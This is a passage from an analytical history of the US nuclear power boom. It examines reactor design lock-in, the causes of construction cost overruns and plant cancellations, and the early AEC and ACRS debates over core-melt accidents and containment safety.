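The same study attributes part of the industry's trouble to the decision to build large reactors before anyone had completed one. It also gives the plants' defenders some support, finding that enough utilities had built reactors at acceptable cost and run them safely and reliably to show that the problems could be solved. Performance later improved a great deal. Since the early 2000s, American reactors have averaged around 90 percent of their maximum output, and many of them are large units ordered in the 1960s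 and 1970s.

This record shows that the designs could work well, but the good years came too late to help the original investment much. At 7 percent interest, a dollar earned 30 years after a plant opens is worth about 13 cents on opening day. The plants performed poorly in their early years, when their owners had the most debt to repay.

### Did the early orders lock in the wrong reactor?

The delay in results also kept utilities from comparing reactor types. Gillespie and colleagues find that competition did little to sort good designs from bad, probably because actual cost figures arrived too late. Cowan argues that the country may have ended up with an inferior technology for a related reason.

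The argument starts from the idea that a technology improves with use. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing the first nuclear plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing the second cut it by another 4 percent. Suppose the first light-water plant would cost $100 million and the first plant of a rival design would cost $90 million. After two light-water plants, the next one costs about $84 million, so a buyer chooses light water. Two plants of the rival design would have brought its cost down to $76 million, but no single buyer wants to pay for the first, a situation economists call lock-in.

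In Cowan's account, light water got its head start mainly from the US Navy, which chose it for submarines. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear vessels and had 33 more under construction. Government subsidies and the turnkey contracts then extended the lead into the civilian market. European countries adopted the American design partly because of the rush of American orders, and their choice reassured American utilities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, which follows Cowan, adds that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

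Gillespie and colleagues argue, more simply, that light water won because it worked better. The AEC tested several other types, including sodium-graphite and heavy-water reactors, and light water proved the cheapest and most reliable in both its experiments and its demonstration plants. According to Di Nucci, the Navy also sent the submarine *Seawolf* to sea with a sodium-cooled reactor, which gave so much trouble that the Navy standardised on the type used in the *Nautilus*. Cowan could answer that light water was already more developed by the time of the AEC's trials, and that a good submarine reactor is not necessarily a good choice for a power station.

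Light water also looked promising before it had much of a lead. Cowan cites a 1954 summary of industry studies that put the cost of electricity from a boiling-water reactor at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.65 for a fast breeder, 0.68 for a pressurized-water reactor and 1.03 for a sodium-graphite reactor. According to the summary, even the gap between the cheapest and most expensive might fall within the margin of error.

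The evidence that another design would have been better is weaker than the evidence for light water's head start. Cowan compares the share of potential output that each reactor type produced worldwide, but acknowledges that the figures do not account for differences in regulation. Giving each country equal weight makes light water look much better, although still worse than heavy water. Nobody can observe what heavy-water or gas-cooled plants would have cost after American companies had built a hundred of them.

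The argument that learning from experience locked the industry into light-water reactors is also hard to reconcile with their costs, which rose as companies built more of them. But utilities chose among reactors years before those costs were known, and in the 1960s they still expected the next light-water plant to be cheaper.

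## Why the plants cost two to three times the estimates

Utilities that ordered reactors in 1966 expected to pay an average of $125 per kilowatt. The plants cost about $240, according to Montgomery and Quirk, and the gap was wider for plants ordered in the next two years.

| Year of order | Average first estimate per kilowatt | Average cost per kilowatt of plants finished by January 1977 | Cost divided by estimate |
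|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $120 | $240 | 2.0 |
| 1966 | $125 | $240 | 1.9 |
| 1967 | $150 | $365 | 2.4 |
| 1968 | $155 | $460 | 3.0 |

These figures are in the dollars of the years when owners spent the money, so they include inflation. For turnkey plants, Montgomery and Quirk used the AEC's uncertain estimate of what the vendor spent. The costs for 1967 and 1968 are probably too low, since the cheapest plants from each year's orders tended to open first. In April 1976, owners still building reactors ordered in 1967 expected them to cost an average of $539.

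In its 1986 study, the Energy Information Administration left out turnkey plants and removed inflation and interest from the costs. The table gives the study's figures in 1982 dollars per kilowatt.

| Construction began | Plants | Estimate at start | Estimate when half complete | Final cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $414 | $623 | 109% |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $552 | $1,062 | 194% |
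| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $683 | $1,407 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $824 | $1,891 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $1,132 | $2,346 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $1,065 | $2,132 | 169% |

In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published the same overrun percentages, with an average of 207 percent. It had converted the 1986 data into 2006 dollars, so its table is not an independent check.

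Removing inflation and interest did not shrink the overruns, partly because the agency removed both from the estimates as well as the final costs. Its sample also runs to 1986 and includes plants that were slow and expensive to build and were still unfinished when Montgomery and Quirk wrote.

Overruns on this scale threatened the economic case for nuclear power. By the usual estimate, a nuclear plant could cost 20 to 40 percent more to build than a coal plant and still match its lifetime cost, according to Multinational Monitor (1986). Montgomery and Quirk find that non-turnkey reactors that opened in 1972 cost about 70 percent more than new coal plants.

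Four explanations recur in the literature: inflation and interest, bottlenecks caused by the rush of orders, tighter safety and environmental rules, and designs that were unfinished when construction began. They overlap, since a new rule can force a builder to redo work on an unfinished design, which delays the plant and adds interest.

### Inflation and interest

Utilities did not foresee how fast prices and interest rates would rise after 1967. A rough calculation shows how much this could have added to the cost of a plant ordered that year. If the $150 estimate allowed for no inflation, and the owner spent the money, on average, in late 1971, when construction prices were about 23 percent higher, the cost rises to $185. If interest also grew from 17 percent of the total cost to 30 percent, roughly the change that Montgomery and Quirk report as plants took longer to finish, the cost reaches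 $219. The actual average was $365, so even on these generous assumptions, inflation and interest explain only about a third of the overrun.

Montgomery and Quirk report that the cost per kilowatt of newly opened reactors rose by 136 percent from 1972 to 1976, while the construction price index rose by 49 percent. They calculate that the increase would have been about 60 percent if nuclear costs had risen only with construction prices and interest rates.

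Most of the rest came from using more labour and materials. The Energy Information Administration found that the total cost of a plant, including financing, rose from about $700 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1966 and 1967 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 and 1975, in 1982 dollars. It attributed roughly three quarters of that increase to larger quantities of land, labour, materials and equipment.

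Interest looks less important in these figures partly because inflation was higher than the financing rate in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. But customers paid in ordinary dollars, and the agency found that inflation and interest during construction caused much of the increase in costs added to the rate base. Utilities could therefore truthfully blame them for a large part of the cost, although the later plants also needed nearly four times as much labour, material and equipment per kilowatt as the first ones.

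The agency adjusted these figures using the Handy-Whitman index of construction costs, as Bupp had in a 1974 study with Derian and others. Montgomery and Quirk object that the index is based partly on the cost of nuclear plants, so adjusting for it hides some of the increase that needs explaining. If they are right, the real overruns were larger than the agency's table shows.

### Bottlenecks caused by the rush

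Utilities ordered about fifty reactors in two years from an industry that had only ten commercial reactors running. In 1967 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy warned that manufacturers might struggle to deliver equipment on time and to the required standard. General Electric announced a major expansion of two manufacturing divisions in October 1968, and Babcock and Wilcox reportedly missed delivery dates because it lacked capacity.

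In March 1970 *Electrical World* published a count of plants delayed by each cause, which Montgomery and Quirk reproduce. Labour trouble had delayed 28 plants, licensing 25, and late pressure vessels 21. Public opposition and construction problems had each delayed 16. A plant could be counted under several causes, and labour trouble does not always indicate a shortage, but the list is consistent with an industry trying to build too much at once.

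The AEC was also overloaded. At the end of 1965, four reactors were waiting for construction permits, and two years later 26 were. The next table shows how long the AEC took to issue a permit, with the number of applications in brackets. In contested cases, an outside party, such as an environmental group or a local government, challenged the application.

| Year of application | All applications, average months | Uncontested | Contested |
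|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 10.5 (13) | 8.7 (7) | 13.8 (6) |
| 1967 | 13.2 (21) | 13.7 (10) | 13.0 (11) |
| 1968 | 22.8 (9) | 16.0 (5) | 31.3 (4) |
| 1969 | 26.5 (9) | 41.0 (1) | 25.0 (8) |
| 1970 | 37.7 (12) | 28.3 (3) | 40.8 (9) |

Some applications covered two reactors. Counted by reactor, the average rose from 12 months to 38.

Uncontested applications also slowed, from an average of about 9 months to 28, which Montgomery and Quirk treat as strong evidence that opponents weren't the only problem. But the average for 1970 covers only three applications, which were probably still open in 1971, when a court ruling forced the AEC to add an environmental review.

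The 1968 applications are a better test. The five uncontested ones took 16 months, nearly twice as long as in 1966. At that pace, an application filed in mid-1968 would have had its permit by late 1969, before any such review. By 1970 the AEC's staff and the ACRS needed at least a year and a half to finish their part of the work, longer than the whole process had taken in 1966.

The effect of permit delays on cost is less clear. Bupp's 1974 study found that plants that took longer to license cost more, but that on-site construction time made no significant difference. The Energy Information Administration later found that slower projects cost more. Its study deserves more weight because it covered many plants that were unfinished in 1974 and used owners' actual year-by-year spending. A late permit could still be expensive, because before the mid-1970s the AEC let utilities do much of the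 work without one. On some projects, workers had put in a fifth of the total hours before the permit arrived.

Montgomery and Quirk conclude that bottlenecks account for most of the cost increases before 1970 but were of secondary importance afterwards. In September 1970 the president of Westinghouse's power business predicted that plants would consistently take five years from order to operation once the orders of 1966 and 1967 were out of the way. Schedules grew longer. Plants begun in 1966 and 1967 took an average of seven and a half years from the start of site work, and those begun in 1970 and 1971 took 11. A second wave of orders may have kept factories and regulators busy, but it is hard to blame the longer schedules mainly on the first rush.

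### New rules for plants already under way

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the AEC had to consider all the environmental effects of a reactor before issuing a permit or licence. The AEC then had to write a new environmental statement for each reactor that was not already running. *Electrical World* estimated in October 1972 that construction had fallen behind at 48 plants since the ruling began to affect schedules.

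The owner of the first Calvert Cliffs reactor, ordered in 1967, estimated its cost at $156 per kilowatt in January 1968 and still at $155 in January 1971. The estimate rose to $201 a year later, and the reported cost after the reactor opened was $414. The average estimate for all reactors ordered in 1967 rose from $148 to $194 between January 1968 and January 1971, and then to $319 over the next two years. Some of the later increase probably came from owners admitting to costs that had already built up, so the timing does not prove that the rules caused it.

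Cost figures exist for a few of the new requirements. In June 1971 *Electrical World* reported that a review of emergency core cooling systems would delay five plants and add $4 million to the cost of a typical reactor. Measures that the AEC required between 1971 and 1973, such as water intakes and noise control, added about $12 million per plant.

The AEC's 1974 cost study estimated that safety and environmental design changes in those years added about $90 million, or $90 per kilowatt, to the cost of a 1,000 MW plant ordered in 1973. Reactors ordered in 1967 overran their estimates by an average of $215 per kilowatt. The changes would explain about 40 percent of that overrun if those reactors had needed all of them at the same cost. The share could be higher, since replacing finished work costs more than changing a drawing.

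Bupp attributed the higher costs mainly to opponents of nuclear power. He concluded that they had used licensing to raise the cost of a reactor to its owner until it matched what they thought the reactor cost society. Montgomery and Quirk, who examined individual cases, found that opponents rarely changed a plant's site or safety features, and knew of no licensing board that had refused a permit. Opponents had more success changing general rules. Small utilities and municipalities had tried to raise antitrust objections at hearings, for example, and in 1970 Congress made an antitrust review compulsory for new applications.

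**Komanoff's model.** Komanoff studied 46 reactors completed between 1972 and 1978 and found that real costs rose with the total size of the nuclear industry, as the Energy Information Administration summarises his work:

cost per kilowatt ∝ (total nuclear capacity)^0.577

Costs therefore rose 49 percent with each doubling of the industry. Komanoff thought this happened because more reactors brought more regulation. He also found that an engineering firm's costs fell by about 7 percent each time it doubled the number of plants it had designed, but this learning was far too slow to offset the trend.

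The agency tried Komanoff's measure and a count of regulations, and neither predicted costs better than the date did. Both rose steadily over time, as did wages, public opposition and the industry's experience, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Komanoff's result is consistent with regulation driving costs, but another cause that grew at the same pace would have produced much the same result.

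The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to many more changes. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026) argues that rising American costs were a policy choice, since some other countries avoided a similar increase. The essay's second part calls the power to order design changes during construction the costliest regulatory tool after the accident. It cites a finding by Jessica Lovering and colleagues that reactors under construction in 1979 and later completed had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to set clearer limits on design changes during construction.

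The Three Mile Island accident cannot explain the cost overruns in Montgomery and Quirk's table, because every plant listed was finished at least two years earlier.

Lovering's study covers 349 reactors in seven countries, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* presents it as a challenge to the usual story that costs always rise. Lovering and co-author Ted Nordhaus both worked at the institute, which favours nuclear power. The study uses construction costs without interest, which understates the cost of delay. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) adds that independently verified figures from China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing.

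The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* also attributes rising costs to regulation. It argues that a lack of standard designs cannot explain why costs have risen so consistently in so many places, including France, where each new class of reactor cost more than the last. Pielke's argument relies instead on countries where costs did not rise. The two arguments are compatible only if rules tightened much more in the countries where costs rose, and testing that would require comparing the rules as well as the costs.

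### Designs unfinished when building began

A construction permit did not require a complete design, so builders could pour concrete while engineers were still deciding what would go inside. This saved time if the rest of the design fit what was already built, but a late change could mean rebuilding finished work.

Owners seem to have discovered the overruns late. When plants begun in 1968 and 1969 were half complete, their owners' estimates included only 27 percent of the eventual overrun. At 90 percent completion, the average estimate was still only $877 per kilowatt, against a final cost of $1,062. These figures exclude inflation and interest, so the increases came from work that owners had not expected to do. The figures do not show whether regulators or engineers had added this work.

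Montgomery and Quirk cite contemporary reports in *Electrical World* that poor initial design and new rules had both caused delays and rebuilding at Indian Point 2 in New York and Surry 1 in Virginia.

Differences between owners are better evidence that rules were not the only cause of high costs, because all the utilities faced the same federal regulator. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities acting as their own construction managers built plants for about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside manager, with other measured factors held equal. Their costs also fell as they gained experience, while outside managers' experience had no visible effect on cost. Komanoff had earlier found higher costs at six plants that utilities designed and built themselves, but the later study included 18 owner-managed reactors. The utilities that managed their own projects may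 have been the most capable ones, but that would also mean that competence affected cost.

Eash-Gates and colleagues tested whether repeating a reactor design made it cheaper to build. For all four of the designs that American utilities built most often, costs rose as more plants were built, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Even when the reactor was standard, the buildings, piping and site work around it often varied from plant to plant.

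A study of one Westinghouse design found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of its cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The containment kept the same dimensions throughout, yet workers installed about 50 percent less concrete and 40 percent less steel per hour. In interviews, workers cited missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and crews who got in each other's way.

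Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 percent of the rise in containment costs from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interrupting work on site. They acknowledge that regulation also influenced some of the rest. Their figure is a poor guide to the boom because the data start ten years after it and most of the increase came after 1987, with a different containment design.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) models the gap between a well-run American plant and a typical one, both entering service in 1987. The typical plant cost $1.31 billion more and took 26 months longer. Rework accounted for 48 percent of the extra cost and low productivity for 30 percent. The paper attributes 41 percent of the total to designers and managers, 26 percent to construction subcontractors, 22 percent to the regulator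 and 11 percent to equipment suppliers.

These shares depend on who is responsible for the rework that results from starting with an incomplete design, which is a central question in the dispute. Forsyth and colleagues attribute all of it to the regulator, and it makes up about 17 of the regulator's 22 percentage points. Attributing it instead to the companies that started building too early raises the share of designers and managers to about 58 percent and lowers the regulator's to about 5. The model also uses an interest rate of 4 percent, far below rates in the 1980s, so it understates the cost of delay.

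### Whether the new rules were an outside shock

Of these rules, the environmental reviews came closest to an outside shock. Congress passed the law requiring them after the rush of orders, applied it to the whole federal government, and was not responding to a defect in reactors. A vendor could hardly have included their cost in a bid in 1966. The antitrust review also had nothing to do with how a reactor worked.

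The review of emergency cooling was different because a utility that ordered a large reactor in 1967 was buying an unfinished design and would have to meet whatever standard the AEC finally set. The cost of meeting that standard was part of the price from the start, though nobody had estimated it.

Other problems emerged only once reactors were running. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) reports that 15 years of operation had revealed many unforeseen safety and health problems that needed correcting. But the industry had ordered dozens of large plants before it had run any, so most of its reactors were already designed or half built when these problems appeared. At the end of 1971, 21 commercial reactors were in service and 89 were in licensing, construction or testing. Six years earlier only 12 had been at those stages, so a change that would have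 affected a few projects then affected dozens by 1971.

Regulators bear some responsibility too. The same agency study finds that the safety authorities were not prepared to handle the problems efficiently. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite a government cost database that lists constantly changing requirements and inflexible quality checks among the causes of rising costs. A necessary safety improvement could cost far more than it should have if regulators issued the rule late or kept changing it.

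These cost figures do not show how much of the overrun each kind of rule caused. The 1971 cooling review added less per plant than the water and noise measures, which supports the view of regulation as an outside shock. But Montgomery and Quirk do not divide the AEC's total of $90 million between safety and the environment, and none of the figures includes the full cost of stopping and redoing work. There is strong evidence that unfinished designs made new rules more expensive, but much weaker evidence of how expensive the rules would have been if the designs had been finished.

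### Cancelled plants and who paid for them

Nearly all the reactors ordered in 1966 were running by April 1976. Most of the cancelled reactors had been ordered later. By Montgomery and Quirk's count, utilities ordered seven reactors and cancelled 16 in 1975 and 1976.

By the end of 1982 utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, or 45 percent of the nuclear capacity they had ordered. According to the Energy Information Administration, they had spent about $10 billion on these reactors, nearly 7 percent of all utility spending on power plant construction since 1972. Over the same period they cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel plants.

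Lower demand forecasts were a reason for about half of the nuclear cancellations. Trouble raising money was the only reason given for cancelling five reactors and contributed to 39 more cancellations. Utilities cited changing regulations for 37, though never as the sole cause, and a loss of nuclear power's cost advantage for 18. State authorities blocked another six. The agency warns that a stated reason may not be the real one. The reasons were also connected, because demand had more time to fall short of the forecast when a plant took 11 years to build, and a plant that had doubled in cost was harder to finance.

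Cancelling plants did not always save money in the long run. The agency thought many of the abandoned plants could still have benefited customers if completed, mainly by replacing electricity from oil and gas. But a utility whose shares traded below the value of its assets had good reason to stop spending.

State commissions decided who paid, after excluding any money the utility had spent imprudently. If a commission allowed full recovery, customers repaid the investment over several years, along with a return on the unpaid balance. If it allowed none, investors bore about half the loss and taxpayers the other half, because the utility could deduct the loss from its taxable income.

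Commissions could also split the cost between customers and investors. For example, a commission might let a utility collect $100 million from customers in ten equal yearly payments but earn no return on the unpaid balance. At 10 percent interest, those payments would be worth about $61 million on the day they were approved, and investors would lose most of the difference.

The agency examined decisions on 33 reactors whose cancellation had cost more than $50 million per site. Commissions most often chose a treatment that put most of the cost on customers and taxpayers. Publicly owned utilities had no shareholders to absorb any of the cost, and six of their reactors accounted for $4.2 billion of the $10 billion.

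## What was known about accidents when the plants were approved

The emergency cooling review that delayed five plants in 1971 grew out of doubts that were several years old. Since late 1965, the ACRS, the AEC's committee of outside experts, had been asking whether safety systems designed for small reactors would also protect the public from an accident in a very large one. No existing experiment could answer the question, and the AEC kept approving large plants while it tried to arrange one that could.

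Until then, most experts had trusted the containment to hold in radioactivity whatever happened inside it. In an unpublished mid-1960s study of a worst-case accident, AEC analysts assumed that someone had left a containment door open.

### The pressure-vessel letter

The pressure vessel around a reactor's fuel and cooling water has steel walls three to ten inches thick. If the vessel split, the water would escape, and the rupture could also wreck the equipment meant to replace the lost water. The lid or its bolts might fly off and pierce the containment. American engineers had published a special code for nuclear vessels in 1963, and they considered a sudden large rupture too unlikely to design for.

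In 1965 Commonwealth Edison applied to build Dresden 2, a 715 MW plant about forty miles from Chicago that would be considerably larger than any the AEC had licensed. Larger vessels needed thicker walls, nobody regularly inspected the vessels of running reactors, and research on how radiation weakens steel had barely begun. David Okrent, a physicist on the committee, pressed General Electric about a vessel rupture. Walker reports that a company representative thought the containment could withstand a partial break but not "a complete break".

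Committee members disagreed about whether a complete break could happen. On 24 November 1965 the committee approved Dresden 2 and sent a general warning, *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), to Seaborg, the AEC's chairman. The committee agreed with the industry that the probability of such a failure was "very low", but it wanted better inspection and, in future plants, cooling systems that would work even if the vessel moved or broke. It expected such precautions to become "desirable, even prudent" as reactors became larger and more numerous and moved closer to cities.

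For the first time, the AEC attached its own statement to a letter from the committee, promising more research. Industry spokesmen were openly hostile. "Why bring it up now?" one asked. "Do they know something we don't know?" A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made reactor vessels, said the possibility of a massive failure had been "reduced to zero".

The critics had a point, since large pressure vessels had an excellent record. Earlier that year, in the dispute over the Bodega Bay plant, the committee itself had told the AEC's staff that engineers must rely on sound principles when they cannot run a test. But the vessels' record came mostly from ones that owners could inspect and repair, and that had not been exposed to years of neutron bombardment.

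The letter did lead to better vessels. In August 1967 the AEC issued detailed guidance on making and inspecting them, and the engineers' society later added much of it to its code. *Pressurized Thermal Shock (PTS) in Nuclear Power Plant Reactor Vessels* (Bender, 1982), a draft by a later committee member, describes "a concerted effort" on vessel safety from 1965 on. By July 1968 the committee was satisfied with the progress on quality. It saw much less progress on plants that could survive a rupture, and drafted another letter about this but never sent it.

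### Why size changed the problem

A loss-of-coolant accident starts when a pipe breaks and the hot, pressurised water around the fuel rushes out. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel still produces heat because the fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive. A reactor's full thermal power is about three times its electrical output, and a few hours after shutdown this decay heat is roughly 1 percent of that thermal power. That would be 16 MW at Oyster Creek and 28 MW at Indian Point 2, which Consolidated Edison wanted to build near New York City.

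The emergency core cooling system is supposed to remove heat from the core by spraying or flooding it with water. If the system fails, the fuel can melt and then burn through the bottom of the pressure vessel. Experts were confident that the containment of a small reactor would hold even then.

Engineers were less sure about the containments of large reactors, because vendors had not enlarged them in proportion to the reactors' power. A containment's ability to absorb heat and pressure depends partly on its volume. If a vendor doubled a reactor's power but increased the containment's volume by only half, each cubic foot would have to absorb a third more heat. Molten fuel might also melt through the concrete floor and into the ground, which engineers called the "China syndrome". It might set off a steam explosion if it came into contact with water, or release gases that could explode.

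The possibility that a melted core could break the containment undermined the idea that a plant had several separate lines of defence. Suppose that emergency cooling and containment each fail once in every thousand times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both will fail in one accident in a million. But if a melted core always breaks the containment, radioactivity will escape whenever the cooling fails, or in one accident in a thousand.

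These numbers are invented, and the AEC had no reliable ones. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the approach of the time as qualitative. Designers chose a set of accidents to protect against, made cautious assumptions and added layers of protection. When the committee, the AEC or a vendor called an accident very unlikely, that was an expert judgement.

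Okrent later searched the records to find out when experts had first connected a melted core with a broken containment. According to *Book Reviews* (Jordan, 1983), which covers Okrent's history of the committee, minutes from November 1965 still treated the two as independent events. By June 1966, a subcommittee was discussing what would happen if a large amount of molten fuel reached the containment. TVA ordered Browns Ferry that month.

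### Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2

The committee expected no trouble with Dresden 3, a copy of the plant it had approved in November 1965. One member, Theos Thompson, predicted "a very easy time". But when members asked in June 1966 what a melted core would do, neither Commonwealth Edison nor General Electric had a satisfactory answer. The committee postponed its decisions on Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2.

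General Electric offered no way to contain a melted core, but it improved the systems meant to prevent melting. It added equipment to flood the core rapidly, alongside the planned sprays and high-pressure injection, and agreed to make the same change at Dresden 2. NRC records show that the company submitted further design revisions on 12 August, four days before the committee gave its approval.

Indian Point 2 was a harder case because, at 916 MW, it was the largest reactor yet to come up for licensing, and many people lived nearby. Consolidated Edison told the committee that even if much of the core melted, water beneath the vessel would keep the fuel from burning through. The company also proposed a water-cooled steel tank under the vessel to catch molten fuel. Westinghouse, the vendor, did not regard this "core catcher" as a proven safeguard and relied mainly on two systems for flooding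 the core.

On 16 August 1966 the committee endorsed both plants. In *Report on Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (1966), it asked for a greater flow of emergency cooling water. In *Report on Dresden Nuclear Power Station* (1966), it judged that the new systems had "a high probability" of preventing a meltdown, but noted that complete details were not yet available. It also wanted stronger precautions against pipe breaks, because a single fault might disable more than one cooling system. For both plants, it asked to review the final cooling design before the builders made irrevocable commitments, and it expected them to resolve the open questions during construction.

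The AEC's two-step licensing was meant to let construction begin before every safety problem was resolved. Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that officials knew the wisdom of this approach was open to dispute, but saw no other way to develop nuclear power quickly.

In December 1964 the licensing board reviewing Oyster Creek decided that Jersey Central had not shown that the plant could run safely at its full planned power. The board let the utility prepare the site but gave it six months to supply more evidence. The AEC's regulatory staff, the utility and General Electric protested, and the staff pointed out that the AEC had never required, at any stage, some of the details the board wanted. In May 1965 the commissioners upheld the board but kept the rule that a permit did not require a complete design.

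### The letter on core melting

The committee had planned to pair its approvals with a general warning, as it had in 1965. By mid-August Okrent, now its chairman, and two colleagues had drafted a letter asking for "a vigorous program of research". They wanted the AEC to make emergency cooling more reliable and to find ways for a reactor to withstand a melted core if the cooling failed. They hoped for well-developed designs within two years. In the draft, they described existing designs as adequate for remote sites but called for more protection near cities.

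To avoid surprising the AEC again, the committee showed the draft letter to Harold Price, the agency's director of regulation, who passed it to the commissioners. On 8 September the commissioners asked the committee not to send it. They did not consider the problem urgent, and they worried that the letter "might lead to misunderstanding by the public". Some local people were already opposing Indian Point 2, and Seaborg feared that the letter would harm the industry. He proposed that a task force study the question first.

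Several committee members objected that they had voted for the two plants on the understanding that the letter would be sent. The committee eventually agreed to hold the letter back because its members liked the idea of a task force, thought they had already made their point to the AEC with the draft, and did not want to look hostile to nuclear power.

The decision kept the draft out of the public hearings on the two plants. The AEC's *AEC Regulatory Staff Makes Evaluation of Proposed Dresden Reactor* announced a hearing on Dresden 3 for 27 September. Anyone who attended could have read the committee's approval of the plant, but not its draft on core melting. On 3 October a licensing board cleared Indian Point 2 for a construction permit.

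Nine days later the committee sent Seaborg *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966), a list of research it wanted. The committee first asked for prompt work on how large masses of molten fuel react with water and steam, then for studies of emergency cooling. It did not state that a melted core might break the containment, though an expert could have guessed that this was the reason.

On 5 October 1966, in the week before that letter, two of the 103 fuel assemblies at the Fermi plant, a commercial reactor in Michigan, partly melted after loose pieces of metal blocked their coolant. The accident released little radiation, and the small sodium-cooled reactor had almost nothing in common with Indian Point 2, but the loose metal came from a device the builders had installed to limit the effects of a meltdown.

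### The Ergen report

The AEC's task force had twelve members. Its chairman, William Ergen, came from the Oak Ridge laboratory and had once served on the ACRS. Six members came from industry and the other five from laboratories and research institutes that the AEC funded. The AEC asked for a report in about two months, but the group took a year.

The group's members soon agreed that if the emergency cooling failed after a loss of coolant, the containment would probably fail too, but they disagreed about how reliable the cooling was. In December 1966 Ergen warned the ACRS that the report might be "too optimistic" because of the group's membership. He and a minority of colleagues thought many of the draft's conclusions were matters of judgement rather than fact. They considered publishing a dissent but dropped the idea after the majority made some changes. The AEC then asked for more emphasis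 on how carefully reactors were designed and how unlikely severe accidents were.

The task force's report, released in October 1967, was the first official publication to acknowledge that a containment might fail after a loss-of-coolant accident. The task force examined the worst case that experts then considered, a complete break in the largest cooling pipe. It found that without working emergency cooling, molten fuel could get through the containment in a few hours to a few days. Too little was known to be certain that any existing containment would hold.

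The task force concluded that a properly designed cooling system would prevent a meltdown. It based this conclusion on small laboratory experiments and recommended more research to confirm it. It also called for higher standards for pipes, pumps and valves, because poor design or bad welds had already caused small leaks in working plants. It suggested only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on ways for a plant to survive a meltdown, although the ACRS had particularly wanted advice on that subject.

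The AEC published the report without drawing attention to it. Officials drafted several press releases, some with a full summary, and the commissioners chose the least informative, which announced only that the task force had finished its work. The AEC also withdrew the number it had assigned to the report, which made copies harder to find.

The AEC's own regulatory staff thought the task force had been too confident about emergency cooling, because "existing test data fall short". The ACRS was more critical. In February 1968 it told Seaborg that the report contained little about better designs, and it repeated its request for research on large meltdowns.

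Other problems were also known by then. The metal tubes around the fuel contained zirconium, which reacts with steam at high temperatures, giving off heat and hydrogen and making the tubes brittle. If they shattered, the core could collapse into a heap that water could not cool. Emergency cooling might also crack the pressure vessel by pouring cold water onto hot steel. Joseph Lieberman, who ran the AEC's safety research, told colleagues that February that the safety margin in existing designs was "not large, at best".

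### Three views of the remaining risk

In February 1968 the vendors' representatives told the AEC that existing designs were "adequately safe without further major R&D". An industry task force that included members from General Electric and Westinghouse had made the argument more fully in March 1967, when it commented on the AEC's research plans. In a letter now in NRC files, the task force objected to spending so much on accidents that would almost certainly never happen. It argued that real accidents seldom follow predictions, and that equipment added to cope with an imaginary accident could create new hazards. The Fermi accident was an example of this, although the task force did not mention it in the letter.

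The task force also complained that the AEC never told companies how much evidence would be enough. Years of government research on the release of radioactivity had produced a great deal of data, yet the regulatory staff still based its safety reviews on a document from 1962. The task force wanted quick experiments to check whether the safety equipment in current plants had any "inadequacies". The AEC's contractor ran tests of that kind more than three years later.

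Cost also mattered to the vendors. James Young of General Electric accepted that large plants needed better emergency cooling, but asked whether the AEC might then relax its requirements for equipment that limits the effects of an accident. The regulatory staff refused, because a major accident was still possible and plants needed equipment to limit its effects as well as to prevent it.

The staff thought the approved plants were fundamentally sound but wanted more evidence. It relied mainly on distance from population centers to protect the public, so it opposed reactors in cities. The ACRS was more willing to consider city sites if the plants had extra protection. The staff replied that any feature it required in a city plant would have to go into every plant, and for that reason it was slower to adopt the committee's ideas. It also had to answer to commissioners who wanted licences without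 long delays and nuclear power that could compete with coal. Edson Case, who directed the work on reactor standards, said in 1967 that engineers could extrapolate all their data to larger plants, but asked "how much confidence" anyone could place in the results.

The ACRS doubted that the margin of safety was as large as the vendors believed. Its executive secretary wrote in March 1967, "Hopefully there is considerable margin but this has yet to be ..." NRC records show that the committee warned the following month that studies of emergency cooling had paid too little attention to fuel that had bent or swollen. Later experiments supported this concern. The committee did not issue licences, so it could raise problems without having to decide which plants to delay.

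Nobody in the three groups asked the AEC to stop issuing construction permits. The staff urged owners of older reactors, some of which had "virtually no" emergency cooling, to check their cooling systems, and builders of new reactors agreed to improve theirs. But neither the AEC nor the committee could yet say whether the improved systems would work in a real accident.

### The safety staff and the late test reactor

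The AEC's regulatory staff grew from 339 in 1964 to 540 in 1971, rising from about 5 percent of the agency's workforce to about 8 percent. Its workload grew much faster as applications for construction permits piled up. In November 1966 the head of reactor licensing said his staff was "swamped". Seaborg estimated the following year that the commissioners spent only about a sixth of their time on regulation.

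An AEC division separate from the regulatory staff controlled the safety research and gave priority to developing the fast breeder, a reactor that would make more fuel than it used. The regulatory staff sometimes had trouble finding out what an experiment would cost or when it would finish. The division also ignored the staff's requests for a study of designs that could withstand a meltdown.

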